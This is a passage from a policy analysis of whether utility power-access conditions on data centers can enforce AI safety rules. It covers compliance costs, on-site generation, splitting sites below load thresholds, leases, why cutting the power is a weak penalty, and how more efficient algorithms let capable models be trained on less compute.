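| Alternative to accepting the condition | Cost if a month is worth $67 million | Cost if a month is worth $833 million |
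|---|---|---|
| Wait two years | $1.6 billion | $20 billion |
| Move and lose six months | $0.4 billion | $5 billion |
| Generate on site for ten years | $3.5 billion | $3.5 billion |

The developer would accept a condition that cost less than $0.4 billion over ten years in the first case, or less than $3.5 billion in the second. Security audits and outside tests at $20 million a year would total $200 million, so the developer would agree to them in both cases. It would refuse a rule that idled the site for one month a year, which would cost $0.7 billion in the first case and $8.3 billion in the second.

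A national rule would make it much harder for developers to avoid a condition by moving. In the first case, waiting would become the developer's cheapest alternative to complying, so the most it would pay to comply would rise from $0.4 billion to $1.6 billion. In the second case, nothing would change, because on-site gas was already the cheapest alternative. When a developer gains more from opening early, a condition's strength depends more on whether it also applies to sites with their own generators.

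Companies could also move abroad, as some did or considered doing when Singapore restricted data centers. Moving could take longer than six months, and a company that handles sensitive data or military work might have fewer places to go.

### Generating power on site

A developer that builds its own power plant can avoid the grid operator's conditions. The American Public Power Association notes that facilities with no grid connection generally fall outside ERCOT's process, although they may still have to register with the Texas commission. ERCOT's queue therefore doesn't show how much capacity developers plan to build off the grid. Some sites combine grid power with their own generation. For example, the campus Crusoe is building for OpenAI in Abilene has permitted gas turbines that could supply about 30% of its power needs.

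ERCOT's timetable shows why a developer might not wait. ERCOT did not expect to publish the transmission plan from its first joint study until fall 2027, and the Texas audit then delayed that study.

On-site generation has its own delays. Developers need turbines, which are in short supply. They also need a gas pipeline and usually an air pollution permit. If turbines arrived six months after grid power would have been available, the gas option in the example would cost an extra $0.4 billion or $5 billion. Many sites would also need spare generators, because they could not draw on the grid when a generator broke down.

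A lawsuit over a power plant in Mississippi is testing how strictly the Clean Air Act's permit requirements apply. xAI runs dozens of gas turbines at the plant to supply a $20 billion data center. The NAACP and other groups sued in April 2026, saying the company had failed to get a required permit and was endangering the health of nearby families. *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit* (Daly and Condon, 2026) reports that the Justice Department asked on June 15 to join the case and have it dismissed. The department said that Mississippi had decided xAI needed no permit and that the data center was critical to the economy and the military.

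A government could cover sites like this one by attaching AI conditions to air or construction permits. But the reasoning in the NAACP's earlier case would cause the same difficulty. An air pollution agency's job is to reduce pollution, so it would need its own instruction from the legislature to consider AI safety.

### Splitting a project to stay below the threshold

Some developers could also avoid a condition by building several smaller sites. The table gives the smallest number of exempt sites that could total 1 GW.

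| Rule or proposal | Largest exempt site | Sites needed for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Federal moratorium bill's equipment test | 20 MW | 50 |
| AEP Ohio tariff | 25 MW | 40 |
| FERC's suggestion for PJM | Just under 50 MW | 21 |
| Texas connection standards | 75 MW | 14 |

Splitting computing across several sites costs more, since each site needs its own land, substation and staff. A single training job also runs less efficiently when its chips are far apart. Serving a finished model is easier to split, because each copy can answer different users.

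ERCOT knew of 157 data centers and cryptocurrency mines just below its threshold, averaging about 56 MW. Their exemption from the Texas pause gives developers an obvious reason to build at that size. These sites are not evidence that anyone was avoiding the rules, since many businesses need a site that size anyway.

Splitting projects undermines an AI rule more than a grid rule. If a developer builds fourteen sites in different places instead of one 1 GW campus, the network may be under less strain, which is part of what the grid rule was meant to achieve. The split does not serve the purpose of an AI rule, because all fourteen sites can run the same model.

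Regulators can add together the loads of related sites, as AEP Ohio does and Pennsylvania's model tariff would. This works well when one company owns all the sites, but a company that rents space from many landlords would be much harder to catch.

### After the power is on

The best time to impose a condition is before the site is connected. Cutting off a working data center hurts its users, and the owner has a contract for service. Judges and politicians are also likely to be more sympathetic to a business losing power it already has than to one still waiting for it. This makes a cutoff harder to carry out, even though a company that has filled a building with chips has far more to lose from it than one with an empty field.

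Governments and utilities have generally treated new and existing data centers differently. The freezes in Dublin and Ohio and the pause in Texas did not apply to existing data centers, and the federal moratorium bill would not either.

Some leverage remains because an operator may want to expand, renew its contract, or move from non-firm to firm service. But a Texas customer may need non-firm service for only about six years. An AI company might replace its models many times during that period, so a one-time safety check would cover very few of them.

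A law could avoid this problem by making the initial contract depend on continued compliance, as Ireland does for renewable electricity. But a developer would consider all its future obligations when deciding whether to sign. If regulators could rewrite those obligations at will, the developer would have to allow for the worst rule they might adopt, and it might look for another site even if the first year's tests were cheap.

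### When the power customer is a landlord

The company that signs the power contract may have no part in training the model. At Abilene, for example, Crusoe develops the data center and OpenAI uses it. A cloud company can also come between the developer and the users, renting its chips to thousands of customers.

If the utility's customer is a landlord rather than the AI developer, that matters little for a minimum demand charge, because the landlord pays the bill and recovers the money in rent. But a landlord cannot test its tenant's models, and a cloud company may not even know what its customers are training.

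A law could require the landlord to put the safety condition into its lease. The tenant would then have to give an inspector access, and the landlord could end the lease if the tenant refused. But a lease can run for many years, and a landlord that needs the rent has little reason to look hard for violations.

An AI developer that rents a data center can also move its work to another site much faster than the owner can relocate the building, as Emerald AI's trial in Virginia and Illinois showed. A developer facing a strict inspection at one site could send its sensitive work to a rented cluster elsewhere, if it could find enough spare chips. A duty on the developer itself would cover its work wherever it ran, so it is a better choice than a condition on a site's power access for rules about testing and security.

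### Why cutting the power is a poor punishment

A power cut stops every computer on the site. Suppose a 500 MW campus has five tenants using 100 MW each, and one of them breaks a safety rule. Disconnecting the campus would also cut off 400 MW to companies that had done nothing wrong. Separate switches for each tenant would solve this, but a cloud company's customers often share equipment, so a switch could not cut off only one of them.

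Cutting power to a data center may fail to stop a dangerous AI system. Backup generators can keep the computers running, and someone may already have copied the model to another site. Power cuts are particularly ill-suited to dealing with stolen models, since cutting off the victim's power does not affect the thief's copy.

Officials might also hesitate to cut off a data center's power because the penalty is so severe. At the hypothetical $10 million in revenue per megawatt per year, a one-day shutdown of a 1 GW site would cost about $27 million in revenue, and the sudden drop in demand could disturb the grid. Nobody would expect the regulator to do this over a late report.

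The threat of a smaller penalty would be more believable than the threat of a complete cutoff. The penalty could be drawing on the operator's collateral or, as EirGrid can do, cutting its contract capacity. A complete cutoff makes more sense in an emergency, when officials know which site is causing harm and need to stop it quickly.

### If capable models need less computing

Power thresholds assume that the AI systems worth regulating need large data centers. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, gives a reason to doubt this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), where he writes that better algorithms have been the main source of progress in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable at the time, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, as Radar Digital's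 *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports.

The London trial's 96 chips drew about 130 kW, or 1.35 kW each. If each such chip performs 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ calculations would need about 12,900 chips and 17 MW, or roughly 22 MW with cooling. That run could fit in a site exempt from AEP Ohio's tariff and would be far below the Texas threshold.

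backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls Kaplan's figures "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. The post adds that the totals include the later training that follows a model's initial training on text. Another commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan was describing most of the models and that the strongest could have needed more. He guessed 3 × 10²⁶ calculations for Claude Fable 5.0 and about 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a larger model whose training Anthropic has put off until January 2027.

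| Calculations in the training run | Power for the chips over 90 days | Over 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ (upper limit for most 2026 Claude models) | 17 MW | 9 MW |
| 3 × 10²⁶ (Nesov's guess for Fable 5.0) | 52 MW | 26 MW |
| 1.5 × 10²⁷ (his guess for the planned model) | 261 MW | 131 MW |

If Nesov is right, a 75 MW threshold would catch the next model but could have missed the site that trained Fable 5.0. He also thinks newer methods may be about three times as efficient, which would let someone reach Fable 5.0's level with about 10²⁶ calculations. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but it would soon cover many ordinary data centers. A developer could also stay below it by training for longer.

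These are the needs of a single training run, but a company also uses chips for experiments, failed runs and testing. Kaplan still regards computing as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A leading developer will therefore probably keep wanting large sites, even if it could train one model in a small one. The threshold is more likely to miss a less prominent group that copies published methods.

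Limits on the models themselves would avoid some of these difficulties. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after its initial training. They would not cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behavior. In response, Kaplan described three drawbacks of using that measure, one of which is that it does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code.

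Companies can also report on their use of computing directly, without involving a utility. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how the company divides its computing, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well it oversees its AI agents. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators check such figures from inside the company. A utility could not get this information from an electricity meter, but voluntary reports cover only the companies willing to publish them.

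The best reply to the argument from algorithmic progress is that a company still needs a great deal of electricity after training if it wants to serve hundreds of millions of people or run vast numbers of AI agents at once. On the same assumptions, a 1 GW site could power about 740,000 chips, 57 times as many as the 90-day training run uses. The company can spread its demand for electricity over many sites, but it cannot easily avoid it.

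Conditions on power access are better suited to risks that grow with the amount of AI in use, such as very large numbers of agents speeding up AI research. They are much weaker against dangers that need only one copy of a capable model, such as help with making a weapon, because a small cluster could run that copy on less power than the lowest large-load threshold.
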